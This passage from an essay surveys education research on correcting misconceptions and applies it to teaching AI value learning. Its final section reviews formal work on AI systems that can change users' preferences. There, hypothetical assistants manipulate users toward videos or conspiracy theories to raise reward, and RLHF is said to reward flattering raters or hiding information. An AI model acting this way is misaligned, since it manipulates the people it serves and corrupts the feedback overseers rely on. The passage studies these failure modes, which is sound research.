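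Slotta and Chi also counted phrases in the students' explanations that treated current as a substance, such as saying a bulb uses it up, or as a process, such as saying it moves everywhere in the circuit at once. Before the lessons, nearly all the students used substance language. Afterwards, the trained students mostly used process language, while the controls' language hardly changed.

The statistics seem to mean that there were 11 students in each group. If so, the gain in test scores is an effect size of about 1.1, but with so few students, the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2. Slotta and Chi also don't mention assigning students to groups at random. They point out that students who did well on a test about the training accounted for nearly all of the change in language, and conclude that people must understand the new category before they can use it. That may be right,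 but students who learn well from a computer lesson probably also learn well from a textbook.

### Follow-ups in heat transfer and engineering

Chi and her colleagues later ran a similar trial, in which they randomly assigned 41 eighth and ninth graders to two groups. One group learned about direct and emergent processes, and the other read about the nature of science. Both then studied diffusion and heat transfer. The trained pupils' diffusion lesson also described diffusion as emergent and included questions that linked it to the earlier training. Chi deliberately combined the training with these additions to find out first whether the combination worked, so we can't credit the result to the general training alone.

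Yang, Santiago Román and colleagues, including Slotta and Chi, tried the method on 60 third- and fourth-year engineering students (*Repairing Student Misconceptions Using Ontology Training*, 2010). They too assigned students at random. The trained group learned about emergent processes, with diffusion as the main example. Both groups then took identical lessons on heat transfer and on microfluidics, the study of how liquids behave in very narrow channels.

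| Trial | Subject tested | Trained group | Control group | Probability of such a difference by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slotta and Chi | Electricity | Gained 29% | Gained 8% | 0.017 |
| Chi | Diffusion | Gained 1.6 standard deviations | Gained 1.4 standard deviations | 0.004 |
| Chi | Heat transfer | Gained significantly | No significant gain | Not significant |
| Yang and colleagues | Diffusion | 15.40 out of 19 | 13.87 out of 19 | 0.037 |
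| Yang and colleagues | Heat transfer | Gained 1.10 out of 18 | Gained 0.97 out of 18 | 0.823 |
| Yang and colleagues | Microfluidics | 3.60 out of 5 | 2.77 out of 5 | 0.027 |

The microfluidics result is the most impressive, because the subject was new to both groups and both had the same lesson on it. The trained students seem to have applied the general idea to microfluidics without anyone pointing out the connection.

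Neither trial found a clear benefit for heat transfer. Chi suggests that her pupils didn't know enough about energy to follow the lesson. That can't explain the result of the engineering trial, because Yang and colleagues had chosen students who had taken several courses in heat transfer and related subjects. Yang's team suspects that those courses interfered with the training, or that the trial's questions didn't test understanding well enough. If the courses did interfere, the method may work less well on alignment researchers, because someone who has spent years fitting reward functions is more like an engineer who has already studied heat than one who has never heard of microfluidics.

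The engineering trial also casts some doubt on using students' language to measure their understanding. Yang and colleagues checked students' explanations of diffusion for emergent-process language, and the trained group scored 17.03 out of 22, compared with 2.97 for the controls. The groups differed by about seven standard deviations on this measure, but by only about half a standard deviation on the multiple-choice questions about diffusion. A course on human values could easily have the same result, with students learning to say that preferences are "constructed" but going on to build the same reward models.

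### Is substance talk a mistake?

Physicists and engineers find it useful to talk about current and heat as substances, as when they say that current flows or that heat escapes through a window. A student who talks this way may therefore not have a mistaken idea that needs replacing.

Sengupta and Wilensky make a similar objection to Chi and Slotta's view that a beginner's idea of current is deeply incompatible with an expert's. They argue that beginners have useful knowledge but sometimes apply it at the wrong level. For example, a student can sensibly describe current as flowing through the wire as a whole, but is wrong to assume that each electron races from the battery to the bulb. Sengupta and Wilensky therefore teach electricity with computer models that show students how the current arises from many simple interactions between particles.

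In an earlier study, Slotta, Chi and Joram found that physicists mostly used process language to explain problems about current, while beginners relied almost entirely on substance language. This supports Chi's claim that experts think about current differently, but it doesn't show that substance language held the beginners back. Both sides also agree that students should learn how a large pattern can arise from many small events, but they disagree about whether to build on the old idea or leave it aside. The trials don't settle this, because they compared category training with ordinary texts, not with lessons that build on students' intuitions.

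Slotta now describes his original training as boring, and wonders whether learning is itself an emergent process that doesn't follow neat steps such as "first establish the correct ontology".

A similar objection applies to the fixed-target picture. Steiner rejects the picture but thinks it does no harm to say that the dolphin trainers' true value was a clean pool. His comparison of preferences to the ideal gas law is close to a category shift, since it can lead people to think of a preference as a useful summary of behaviour instead of a thing stored in the head. Slotta and Chi's air-filled cylinder could almost serve as the first lesson in a course on this shift, but a good course would also have to teach students when it works well to talk as if wants were fixed.

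### Lessons that weaken belief in racial essences

Some trials deal with a misconception closer in form to the fixed-target picture. Psychological essentialism is the belief that members of a group share a hidden inner essence that makes them what they are. Genetic essentialism about race is the belief that this essence lies in the genes, so that members of one race are genetically alike, races are genetically separate, and genes explain most differences between them. People who believe this attribute what others do to a hidden, fixed cause, much as people with the fixed-target picture attribute choices to a hidden utility function. The parallel is loose because essentialism is about groups, while the fixed-target picture is mainly about individuals.

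Donovan (2022) describes an early trial, published in 2019, in which his team randomly assigned 166 eighth and ninth graders to spend a week learning about either human genetic variation or climate variation. The genetics lessons changed how the pupils thought about differences between racial groups and reduced what the team calls cognitive forms of prejudice. The team found similar results in two further computer-based trials, with 176 adults and 721 school pupils.

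*Humane genomics education can reduce racism* (Donovan, Weindling and colleagues, 2024) reports a later, larger trial with 1,063 pupils and 15 teachers in six US states. Half of each teacher's classes spent three weeks on ordinary school genetics, such as how parents can pass on a single gene, and then three weeks on the genetics of human variation. The other half took the same lessons in the opposite order. The researchers could therefore compare the two units after three weeks, and check at the end whether the first group had caught up.

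The new lessons mainly taught that only about 0.1 per cent of the human genome differs from person to person, and that about 95 per cent of that variation is found within populations from the same part of the world and 5 per cent between them. American pupils and adults typically guess that 37 per cent of genetic variation lies between racial groups, which is closer to the figure for dog breeds. The lessons also explained that complex traits result from many genes and many features of the environment acting together.

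After three weeks, the pupils who had taken the new lessons knew more about genomics, saw races as less genetically separate and believed less in genetic essentialism than those who had studied ordinary genetics. The second half of the trial produced the same pattern. The pupils also moved towards the view that race is a social category, although the lessons never taught that view or mentioned essentialism by name.

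The change was real but modest. Donovan and colleagues estimate that 14 pupils have to take the lessons for one to change their mind, which is about two in a class of 30. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 8 to 131 pupils. At 131, only one pupil in every four or five classes would change their mind. The teachers also received 40 hours of training, which few schools could easily provide.

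Pupils might have learned which answers their teachers wanted to hear. The researchers checked for this with a list experiment, which lets people reveal an unpopular opinion without admitting to it individually, for instance by saying only how many statements on a list they agree with. They found no sign that pupils were hiding essentialist views. But they ran the check before the lessons began, so the lessons themselves could still have taught some pupils what to say.

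Donovan and colleagues gave 1,001 undergraduates one-hour online lessons with different combinations of the material to find out which part of the teaching mattered. The facts about variation within and between groups reduced essentialism more than the lessons on how genes and environments interact. The effect didn't depend on cultural values closely correlated with students' politics. This suggests that a single fact can weaken a broad intuition if it contradicts something specific that the intuition leads people to expect.

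A course on value learning could try something similar with preference reversals. Students could predict how often people who choose the safe bet will also ask a higher price for it, and then learn that in Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, these people usually asked more for the other bet. Students could also choose between the bets and price them themselves first, which would add cognitive conflict. But while the 5 per cent figure directly contradicts the belief that races are genetically separate, someone who believes values are fixed could still explain preference reversals by saying that people misreported their true preferences.

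Donovan and colleagues also warn that ordinary teaching can make a misconception worse. In earlier trials, pupils who were taught how common diseases such as sickle cell anaemia are in different racial groups came to believe more strongly in genetic essentialism. They inferred something false about race from the examples, although the lessons contained no false statement about it. Courses that introduce value learning through a robot searching for a hidden number θ could conceivably strengthen the belief that people have such a number, even if the lecturer never claims that they do.

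### A refutation text for the fixed-target picture

None of these trials involved teaching AI safety or measuring beliefs about human values, so they offer only indirect evidence about how to teach AI safety. The refutation text below, for the claim "the AI must find our true utility function", is an illustration that nobody has tested.

> Many people think that an AI can serve us well only if it finds our true utility function, which already gives every outcome an exact score before anyone asks us. This is not correct. Nobody has shown that people have such a function, and in experiments with bets, people often choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. Some of our wants are clear and lasting, such as wanting a sick child to recover, but others take shape as we decide and can depend on how someone asks. An AI can act on the clear wants, ask about the others and avoid steps that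 are hard to undo, without assuming that an exact answer already exists.

The text rejects the claim that an AI *must* find such a function, but doesn't claim that people have no utility function. Even someone who believes in true values could accept most of it, since an AI that is unsure of those values can still avoid irreversible mistakes. The flat second sentence is the riskiest part. Refutation texts depend on saying clearly that the old idea is wrong, but doing so could overstate how much researchers know. The first sentence would also introduce newcomers who have never heard of a utility function to the idea that the rest of the text argues against.

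To test it fairly, researchers would give a second group the same facts about bets and sick children without the first two sentences. They would need questions that neither text answers directly, such as what an assistant should do when its user gives two different answers. Some questions should have an obvious answer, like choosing the cheaper of two identical electricity tariffs, to identify readers who have concluded that people don't really want anything. If the benefit were as small as the 0.33 that Schroeder and Kucera found for university students, they would need about 145 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

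## What persists after instruction: studies of physics students and physicists

Most of those trials tested people soon after a lesson, and on the same subject. At the University of Colorado, Charles Baily and Noah Finkelstein studied what physics students do with a strange new idea once the course moves on to another topic. Many students believe that an electron in an atom has an exact position at every moment and that a measurement reveals it, a belief with the same form as the fixed-target picture. Physicists call such a quantity a hidden variable, because it has a definite value that quantum theory leaves out. Designers who give Harriet a hidden θ in the paperclip game treat her values in much the same way.

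### One experiment taught in three ways

In the double-slit experiment, physicists fire electrons one at a time at a barrier with two narrow slits. Each electron makes a single dot on a screen behind the barrier, as a particle would. But after many electrons, the dots form stripes, which normally appear when a wave passes through both slits and overlaps with itself.

Baily and Finkelstein (2014), in *Teaching Quantum Interpretations*, compared three courses for engineers whose instructors explained this result differently. At the end of term, about 250 students watched a simulation in which a bright blob passes through both slits before a single dot appears on the screen. They then read three fictional students' opinions and said whom they agreed with and why. The first fictional student thinks the electron goes through one slit, and the blob is large only because we don't know where the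 electron is. The second thinks the blob is the electron, which goes through both slits. The third thinks we can't know what the electron does before it reaches the screen. The real students also said whether an unobserved electron in an atom still has "a definite (but unknown) position" at each moment.

| Instructor | What he taught about the slits | Students' views on the slits | Students' views on a definite position in atoms |
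|---|---|---|---|
| A | Each electron goes through one slit, but finding out which would destroy the stripes | "One slit" and "we can't know" were about equally popular | A clear majority agreed |
| B | Each electron spreads out as a wave, goes through both slits and ends up at one point | Over half chose "both slits" | Agreement was the most common answer |
| C | Asking which slit makes little sense, so concentrate on calculating the stripes | Evenly split between the three | Agreement was the most common answer |

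Instructor A had told his class that atomic electrons are always particles in one place, so his students were repeating what they had learned. Instructors B and C hadn't discussed this when they taught about atoms, and many of their students went back to the everyday idea of a particle. Instructor B wanted his students to reject the statement about atoms, but about three quarters of them didn't. He had assumed they would apply the lesson about the slits to atoms without help.

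*Teaching and understanding of quantum interpretations in modern physics courses* (Baily and Finkelstein, 2010), an earlier comparison of two courses, shows that individual students can hold inconsistent views. Of those who said an electron goes through both slits as a wave, 46 per cent also said that an electron in an atom has a definite position.

A general discussion late in the course didn't fix this. *Interpretation in Quantum Physics as Hidden Curriculum* (Baily and Finkelstein, 2010) describes an instructor who taught the wave explanation in two academic terms. In the second, he added two lectures on interpretation near the end but didn't mention atoms in them. His students were still more likely to agree than disagree that atomic electrons have definite positions. A course that spends weeks on inferring reward functions and one late session on whether people have them could easily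 have the same result.

Some students knew that their intuition differed from the expected answer. Baily and Finkelstein (2010) interviewed 19 students for *Refined Characterization of Student Perspectives on Quantum Physics*. One argued that an electron has a mass and a charge, so it must have a position too. Ten of the 19 preferred some version of definite positions, and seven of these pictured the electron simply as a small localised particle. Only three of the seven were confident that they were right. The other four distinguished what made sense to them from what they took to be the correct answer. A survey may therefore record what students think their teacher wants to hear, even if their own view has not changed.

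### A course that named the assumption

Baily and Finkelstein then designed their own course. In *Interpretive Themes in Quantum Physics* (2011), they list three aims: to make students' everyday expectations explicit, to present evidence against them, and to come back to them across many topics. The lecturers gave names to the competing interpretations so that students could identify the one they already held. They also showed real data where they could, because students in earlier courses had doubted that anyone could fire one electron at a time.

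One set of lectures used single photons, the smallest units of light. A beam splitter is a partly reflecting mirror that gives a photon two possible paths. If there is a detector at the end of each path, a photon sets off one or the other but never both, so it seems to take a single path. Physicists can then add a second beam splitter where the paths meet again. With it in place, changing the length of just one path changes how often each detector goes off, which is hard to explain if half the photons never took that path. In a later version, physicists insert or remove the second splitter after the photon has passed the first, and the result still depends on whether the second splitter is there. On any ordinary account of cause and effect, their later choice can't have determined whether the photon took one path or two.

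Students voted on what the photon does and argued about it in class. Most of these questions had no single correct answer. The lecturers preferred the wave explanation but didn't mark students on which interpretation they chose. When the class reached the hydrogen atom, the lecturers pointed out that an electron's position would be another hidden variable. They also asked how a small particle could orbit a nucleus with zero angular momentum, the value the theory gives for the electron's lowest energy state.

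Baily (2011) reports in *Perspectives in Quantum Physics* how the answers changed over the term, based on 94 responses at the start and 90 at the end.

| Statement | Agreed before | Agreed after | Disagreed before | Disagreed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unobserved electron in an atom has a definite position | 72% | 26% | 19% | 57% |
| Quantum probabilities are mostly due to the limits of our instruments | 46% | 18% | 22% | 61% |

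Of the four courses Baily and Finkelstein compared in 2011, this was the only one in which a clear majority of students rejected the idea that electrons in atoms have definite positions. A second run of the course gave similar results. Students didn't seem to resent the philosophy, since 98 per cent said at the end that they found quantum mechanics interesting, up from 85 per cent.

The change is large, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give. Baily and Finkelstein helped teach the course they were evaluating, and by the end of term their students knew which interpretation the two favoured. Students read in the survey that their answers wouldn't affect their marks, which should have reduced the pressure to please but couldn't remove it, and the interviews suggest that some students keep a private view. Also, nobody tested the class again a year later.

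The results also don't show that students learned to apply the idea to new topics on their own. The new course did much better than Instructor B's on atoms, which the new course's lecturers had discussed at length. Baily and Finkelstein found no significant difference between the two approaches at the end of term on the more general statement about instruments. Baily does report that students became more consistent. Among those who rejected the one-slit view, 23 per cent still gave an answer about atoms that implied definite positions, compared with 33 per cent in earlier courses. He calls the difference highly significant, but his margins of error of 4 and 6 points imply that a gap this large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

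The safest conclusion is that explicit teaching works for the topics it covers. A lecturer who wants students to question the fixed-target picture when they train a reward model should therefore discuss it in the lecture on reward models, even if the lecture on inverse reinforcement learning already covered it.

### Right answers that come slowly

These students had studied quantum physics for a few months. To see whether an old intuition fades with longer training, psychologists have tested people on ideas usually learned in childhood and measured how quickly they answer.

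Scientific American reported that in 2012 Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel asked 150 college students to judge 200 statements as true or false as quickly as possible. The statements came in sets of four, such as this one about matter.

| | Counted as true in science | Counted as false in science |
|---|---|---|
| Seems true | Rocks are composed of matter | Fire is composed of matter |
| Seems false | Air is composed of matter | Numbers are composed of matter |

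The four sentences are equally long and have the same grammar. If learning the science replaces the old idea, students who know the science should find the sentence about air as easy as the one about rocks. If the old idea survives, the sentences about air and fire should be harder, because the old idea and the science give different answers. Students were slower and less accurate on statements with this kind of conflict in all ten subjects, which ranged from astronomy to fractions.

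*Ghosts of Theories Past* (Shtulman and Valcarcel, 2011) reports results by topic for an earlier group of 65 students. On life and the body, students were right 94 per cent of the time when intuition and science agreed ("fish are alive") and 71 per cent when they conflicted ("coral is alive"). Their average response time was 2.8 seconds when the two agreed and 3.4 seconds when they conflicted.

Shtulman and Harrington (2016), in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, gave the statements to 104 students and to 48 older adults averaging 65 years old, ten of whom were science professors. The older adults had known most of the science for decades and were about as accurate as the students, but the conflicting statements slowed them by an average of 0.69 seconds, compared with 0.36 for the students.

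| Older adults | Number | Extra time on conflicting statements | Drop in accuracy on conflicting statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science professors | 10 | 0.46 seconds | 9 points |
| Humanities professors | 11 | 0.82 seconds | 13 points |
| Other professions | 27 | 0.72 seconds | 20 points |

Shtulman and Harrington describe the three delays as comparable because the differences between them weren't statistically significant. But the scientists did have the shortest delay, and with only ten of them, the test could easily have missed a real difference. Age may not fully explain why the older group had a longer delay than the students, since nearly two fifths of the difference came from fractions, which many people stop practising when they leave school.

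Most of the professors were also answering questions outside their own field. Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, raise this as a problem for several studies of experts. A biologist who works on reactions inside cells may think about whether plants are alive no more often than anyone else does. In one of those studies, biology professors at Yale took longer to classify plants as living than to classify animals as living, although the difference was smaller than for students.

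Allaire-Duquette and colleagues (2021) scanned the brains of 25 physicists with doctorates while the physicists judged naive scientific ideas and similar statements that don't tempt people into a mistake. The physicists were slower and less accurate on the naive ideas, and frontal brain regions that help people hold back a first response were more active. Shtulman and Harrington describe similar activity in other physics experts who looked at circuits that seem intuitively right but are physically impossible.

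### Suppressed ideas or hard questions

Shtulman and his co-authors think that scientific training overrides an old theory without erasing it. On this view, a physicist who reads "air is composed of matter" begins to form two answers and has to suppress one. But in *Bundles of Contradiction*, Shtulman and Lombrozo acknowledge that response times are indirect evidence. Instead of two whole theories, people might have a collection of conflicting fragments, or one theory that contradicts itself in places.

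A simpler explanation is that the conflicting statements are harder. People take longer to confirm that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is, and we usually attribute this to penguins being less typical birds, not to people suppressing a theory that penguins aren't birds. Coral is likewise a less typical living thing than a fish. Statements with the same grammar can still differ in how familiar their subjects are.

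Some of the items are also debatable. A flame is largely hot gas, so a careful chemist might hesitate over "fire is composed of matter" for good scientific reasons. In the 2011 study, students got only 47 per cent of the conflicting statements about evolution right, and 50 per cent of those about mechanics. They could have done as well by guessing, so many of them probably didn't know the science that was supposed to be competing with their intuition.

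Brain scans don't settle the matter, since regions that help people suppress a response can also become more active when a task is hard for other reasons. Studies of Alzheimer's disease offer better support for the idea of suppression. Unlike healthy people of the same age, patients asked what it means to be alive tended to mention movement, as young children do, and they judged the sun and the wind to be alive. The patients did as well as others on similar tasks about physical objects, so general confusion doesn't explain their answers. The disease seems to have weakened their grasp of the scientific idea and left the childhood one in place. They might instead have lost what they once learned and worked out a new answer from how things look, but even then people would still be falling back on the childhood idea.

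Shtulman and Young tried to make the scientific answer come faster. In one experiment, 100 students judged 480 statements about life and matter. Between statements, some saw scientific images, such as a diagram of the forces on an object, others saw everyday images, such as dumbbells, and others saw none. The scientific images made students a little more accurate, but no faster. Students who saw everyday images were no less accurate than those who saw none, which suggests that the everyday meaning was already their default.

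In another experiment, 138 students paused halfway through the test for a seven-minute tutorial on either life or matter. Much like a refutation text, the tutorial explained the science and corrected the usual mistake, such as the belief that matter is whatever we can see or touch. Before the tutorial, students were about 10 percentage points less accurate on counterintuitive statements than on intuitive ones. Afterwards, the gap was 4 points in the subject they had studied, and it didn't shrink in the other.

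Students took 138 milliseconds longer to respond to counterintuitive statements than to intuitive ones before the tutorial, and 101 milliseconds longer after it. But the delay shrank just as much in the subject they hadn't studied, so practice with the test, rather than the tutorial, seems to explain the change. Much of the change arose because students were answering everything faster.

Shtulman and Young conclude that teaching can help people choose the scientific answer but can't remove the conflict with intuition. Their results fit that view, although a seven-minute tutorial is a weak test of it. Someone who has just read that all matter has weight still needs time to work out that smoke is matter and therefore has weight, whether or not they are also suppressing an old theory. A better test would give students months of practice with the counterintuitive cases and then see whether the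 delay disappeared. For now, it seems likely that people suppress a few ideas they form early, such as the link between life and movement, and less certain that they suppress the rest.

### Reminders at the point of use

Shtulman and Harrington suggest that daily life sustains old theories. We talk about sunrise and warm coats, and a coat does feel as if it produces heat. Shtulman and Lombrozo add that people probably keep these theories because they are useful. Language and usefulness also support the fixed-target picture. We can usually guess what people want by watching how much effort they make, and an engineer who trains a "reward model" on "human preferences" is using terms that assume a fixed target. A researcher could agree with Steiner and still return to work that depends on the idea they have just rejected.

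If old intuitions survive in this way, a single good lesson won't be enough, and a reminder at the moment of use could help more. *Priming Counterintuitive Scientific Ideas* warns that science students tend to fall back on intuition under pressure, and an engineer with a deadline may do the same. A delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters to someone who spends three months writing a paper. The assumption of a fixed hidden target is more likely to go unnoticed in steps that people take without thinking, such as copying the usual formula for turning comparisons into scores.

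No experiment has compared reminders with lessons over several months. Shtulman and Young's results don't clearly favour reminders, since their images helped only slightly, while their short tutorial helped a good deal, at least on a test given immediately afterwards. The quantum courses are a stronger argument for reminders, because lessons that changed how students thought about the double-slit experiment often didn't change how they thought about atoms.

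A reminder could be small. The form that a team fills in before collecting ratings could have a question about which answers the same person would probably repeat next week. A homework problem about Harriet could cover what the robot should do if she has never thought about the value of a staple. A code review could include the question "Does this treat disagreement as error, and should it?" People soon learn to tick a box without reading it, so a question that needs a written answer would probably work better.

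### Where electrons stop being a good comparison

The comparison with quantum physics could make the fixed-target picture look more mistaken than anyone has shown it to be, because nobody has proved anything about hidden values as strong as the theorem physicists have about hidden variables.

In 1935, Albert Einstein and two colleagues argued that quantum theory must be incomplete, because particles have definite properties that it doesn't describe. For decades, physicists could treat this as a matter of philosophical taste. Then, in 1964, John Bell found a way to test it, and Baily sets out the proof. Two particles fly apart with opposite spins. If experimenters measure both along the same direction, one result is always +1 and the other −1. Suppose that each particle carries a definite answer for every possible direction, and that measuring one particle can't affect the other. Let *E*(*a*,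 *b*) be the average product of the two results when the experimenters measure one particle along direction *a* and the other along direction *b*. Bell proved that for any three directions:

|*E*(*a*, *b*) − *E*(*a*, *c*)| ≤ 1 + *E*(*b*, *c*)

According to quantum theory, *E* is minus the cosine of the angle between the two directions. If *b* lies halfway between *a* and *c*, at 60 degrees from each, then *E*(*a*, *b*) and *E*(*b*, *c*) are both −0.5, and *E*(*a*, *c*) is +0.5. The left side of Bell's rule is then 1 and the right side is 0.5, so quantum theory breaks the rule. Alain Aspect and his colleagues carried out the first definitive test in 1981, using pairs of photons, and the results matched quantum theory's predictions.

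These results rule out definite hidden answers only if a measurement in one place can't influence a particle far away. Pilot-wave theory drops that condition. In this theory, an electron always has a definite position and a real wave guides it, and the predictions match those of ordinary quantum mechanics. A student who says that atomic electrons have definite positions therefore isn't contradicting any experiment. Three of the 19 students interviewed held a view like this, although their instructors had taught something else.

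In class, Baily and Finkelstein argued that hidden variables don't exist "as a matter of principle", which is more than Bell's theorem shows. Their point about angular momentum has a similar gap, since in the standard pilot-wave account the electron in that state can stay still. The fall in agreement from 72 to 26 per cent therefore measures how many students moved towards their lecturers' interpretation, not how many corrected a mistake.

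Physicists also disagree about what quantum physics describes. Baily and Finkelstein cite a 2009 survey of people who taught the subject and used it in their research. About 30 per cent thought of the wave function, the theory's central mathematical object, as a physical wave, and nearly half thought it contains only information. Of those with a clear preference, only half were confident that the other view was wrong.

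The closest parallel to Bell's argument in the study of human values may be Lichtenstein and Slovic's calculation that true preferences plus random slips couldn't explain their students' answers about bets. Like Bell, they ruled out a whole family of explanations, whatever the hidden quantities were. But their family is much smaller, because it includes only accounts in which people slip at random and at fixed rates. Someone can still believe that people have definite preferences by supposing that pricing distorts them in a regular way, which is far easier to accept than particles influencing each other at a distance.

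People are also harder to test than electrons. A physicist can prepare thousands of electrons in the same state and measure each one once, but a psychologist who asks the same person twice has to allow for memory, boredom and the chance that the first question changed the second answer.

A course on human values therefore shouldn't measure its success by how many students give up the fixed-target picture. Baily's discussion of one student, whom he calls Student A, suggests looking instead at whether students can examine and explain their assumptions. Student A was as sure at the end of the course as at the start that an electron always has a position, but he could now say what he was assuming: "This is the idea of realism, and I completely agree with it." Baily counted this as progress because the student had examined his intuition and could put it into words. An exam on value learning could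 ask students to state the fixed-target picture, give the best evidence against it and explain how a defender would reply. Students who still accept the picture could earn full marks.

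## Value learning when preferences change and the AI can change them

An AI system that talks to someone every day has many chances to change what they want, and its developers may unintentionally reward it for doing so. Carroll, Foote and colleagues formally modeled this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024).

They give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her be healthier and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. If the developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well, and she would end up content with a diet that would once have horrified her.

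### A reward function that can change

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It has states, actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores each step. For a cleaning robot, the state is the condition of the room and an action might be picking up a sock. The reward function is fixed, so nothing the robot does to the room changes how many points it gets for picking up a sock.

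In a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, the scoring can change too. Carroll and colleagues add a set of "cognitive states" that the person might be in. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function *R*_θ, and the rule for what happens next covers the person as well as the world:

probability of (*s*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁), given (*s*ₜ, θₜ, *a*ₜ)

Here *s* is the state of the world, *a* is the AI's action and *t* is the step number. In Harriet's paperclip game, θ stayed the same throughout, but here an action can change it. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person scores a step, such as beliefs and moods, because current methods of learning rewards can't separate these from preferences.

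The same step can score well under one θ and badly under another, and the model does not specify which score should count. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

### A nudge towards short videos

Suppose a woman spends her evenings reading novels, and an app can leave her alone or nudge her towards short videos. The numbers in this example are invented.

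| | Score by today's preferences | Score by tomorrow's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | 5 | 5 |
| Nudge her | 2 | 9 |

She will still prefer novels tomorrow unless the app nudges her, which will make her prefer videos. The 9 comes from her preferences after the nudge.

The app should leave her alone under today's preferences, where that option scores 5 and the nudge scores 2. Under tomorrow's preferences it should nudge her, because the nudge scores 9 and leaving her alone still scores 5. Adding the scores favors the nudge, 11 to 10. But if the nudge has to score higher than leaving her alone under both sets of preferences, today's scores rule it out. With a weighted average, the nudge wins when tomorrow's preferences get more than three sevenths of the weight, but the table gives no basis for choosing the weight.

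Comparing the 9 with the 5 also assumes that both sets of preferences use the same scale. If the nudge turned her into someone who gives everything high marks, a 9 wouldn't mean she was better off.

Suppose a developer assumes that preferences are fixed, records the user's satisfaction each evening, and trains the app to maximise the total. Over 30 evenings, leaving the user alone earns 150. Nudging her every evening earns 2 on the first and 9 on each of the other 29, which makes 263, so training favours the nudge. The developer would probably conclude that the app had discovered that the user always liked videos.

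Carroll and colleagues give a starker example, in which an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. The original Bob scores this at −100, but the conspiracy theorist he becomes scores it at 100. Leaving the original Bob alone scores 10 per step. Over three steps, showing him conspiracy theories totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 30 for leaving him alone, so converting him gives the higher total from the third step. They also prove a more general result for simple cases where one action changes a person permanently. If the AI can get a higher average reward after the change than it ever could without making the change, then maximising the sum of each moment's reward over a long enough period always favours making it.

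Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives but can create others. Clickbait, for example, gets more clicks today but loses the user's trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead has an incentive to avoid it.

### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which preferences should count. The third column below applies each one to 30 evenings in the example of the woman who reads novels.

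| Notion | Preferences that judge each evening | What the app does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has that evening | Nudges | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Nudges | Ignores any earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Those she has at the start | Leaves her alone | Can lock in her starting preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the app | Leaves her alone | Gives up on helping her preferences improve |
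| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has that evening, but the app mustn't alter how they develop | Leaves her alone | Often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those she has that evening, with no thought for later ones | Leaves her alone | Still favours clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
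| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to have | Leaves her alone | Often too cautious |

Recommender systems that learn from clicks come closest to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it. A model can therefore earn a good rating by flattering the rater or hiding information.

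Under five of the eight notions, the AI leaves the woman alone. This may seem right, but these notions have problems in other cases. If she had started out preferring videos, an AI optimizing initial reward would keep nudging her towards them, and would pull her back if she later drifted towards novels.

Optimizing initial reward can also lead people to abandon the preferences it is meant to serve. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition persuades him to become one and keeps encouraging him to continue after he finds that he hates the life.

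Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, under which a policy passes only if it does at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Among these policies, the AI picks one that can't be improved under one reward function without doing worse under another. This allows influence that every possible version of the person would welcome, though in Bob's case only inaction passes. The possible versions include any that the AI could produce, so a more persuasive AI may have more of them to satisfy.

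Carroll and colleagues then describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised, she is glad it did and wants more nudges. Her numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but a formula that uses only the numbers has to treat them alike.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight notions of alignment either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their small examples show that each notion can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users or whether other notions would fail too. The comparison between Bob and Diana is a broader argument, but it depends on leaving out facts that might distinguish the two cases, such as whether the AI told the truth. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this, but doubt that designers could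 ever include every relevant fact.

### Governing how preferences form

Kanwal and Tran, who presented *Constructive Alignment* at a workshop in January 2026, want to govern the process by which preferences form. Like Carroll and colleagues, they treat preferences as something the AI's actions can change. They divide preferences into layers, from momentary urges to lasting values, and track the person's beliefs separately. They also separate what the AI does from how designers have it present information and ask questions. The AI should then improve the person's well-being within five constraints:

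- Inner coherence limits the total conflict between a person's layers of preference.
- Reflective endorsement requires that the person, looking back at the end, doesn't reject the path they took.
- Bounded influence limits how far and how fast preferences can move from where they would have gone under some baseline policy.
- Epistemic integrity requires that the AI doesn't, on average, worsen the factual errors behind a person's preferences.
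- Empowerment favours keeping the person's options open when the AI is unsure what they want.

Tracking beliefs separately is an improvement because it can distinguish Bob from Diana. Conspiracy theories would give Bob false beliefs, but a nudge to exercise needn't give Diana any. Tracking beliefs doesn't help in the case of the woman with the novels, who can come to prefer videos without believing anything false.

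Some of the other constraints would allow things they seem meant to prevent. An assistant could improve a reluctant heroin addict's inner coherence by talking him out of wanting to quit, since he would then have less inner conflict. If he ended up content, the change would also satisfy reflective endorsement. Bounded influence might stop the assistant, but if the baseline for measuring influence is leaving him alone, it would also limit how much the assistant could help him quit. Kanwal and Tran recognise that this baseline is inadequate for addiction.

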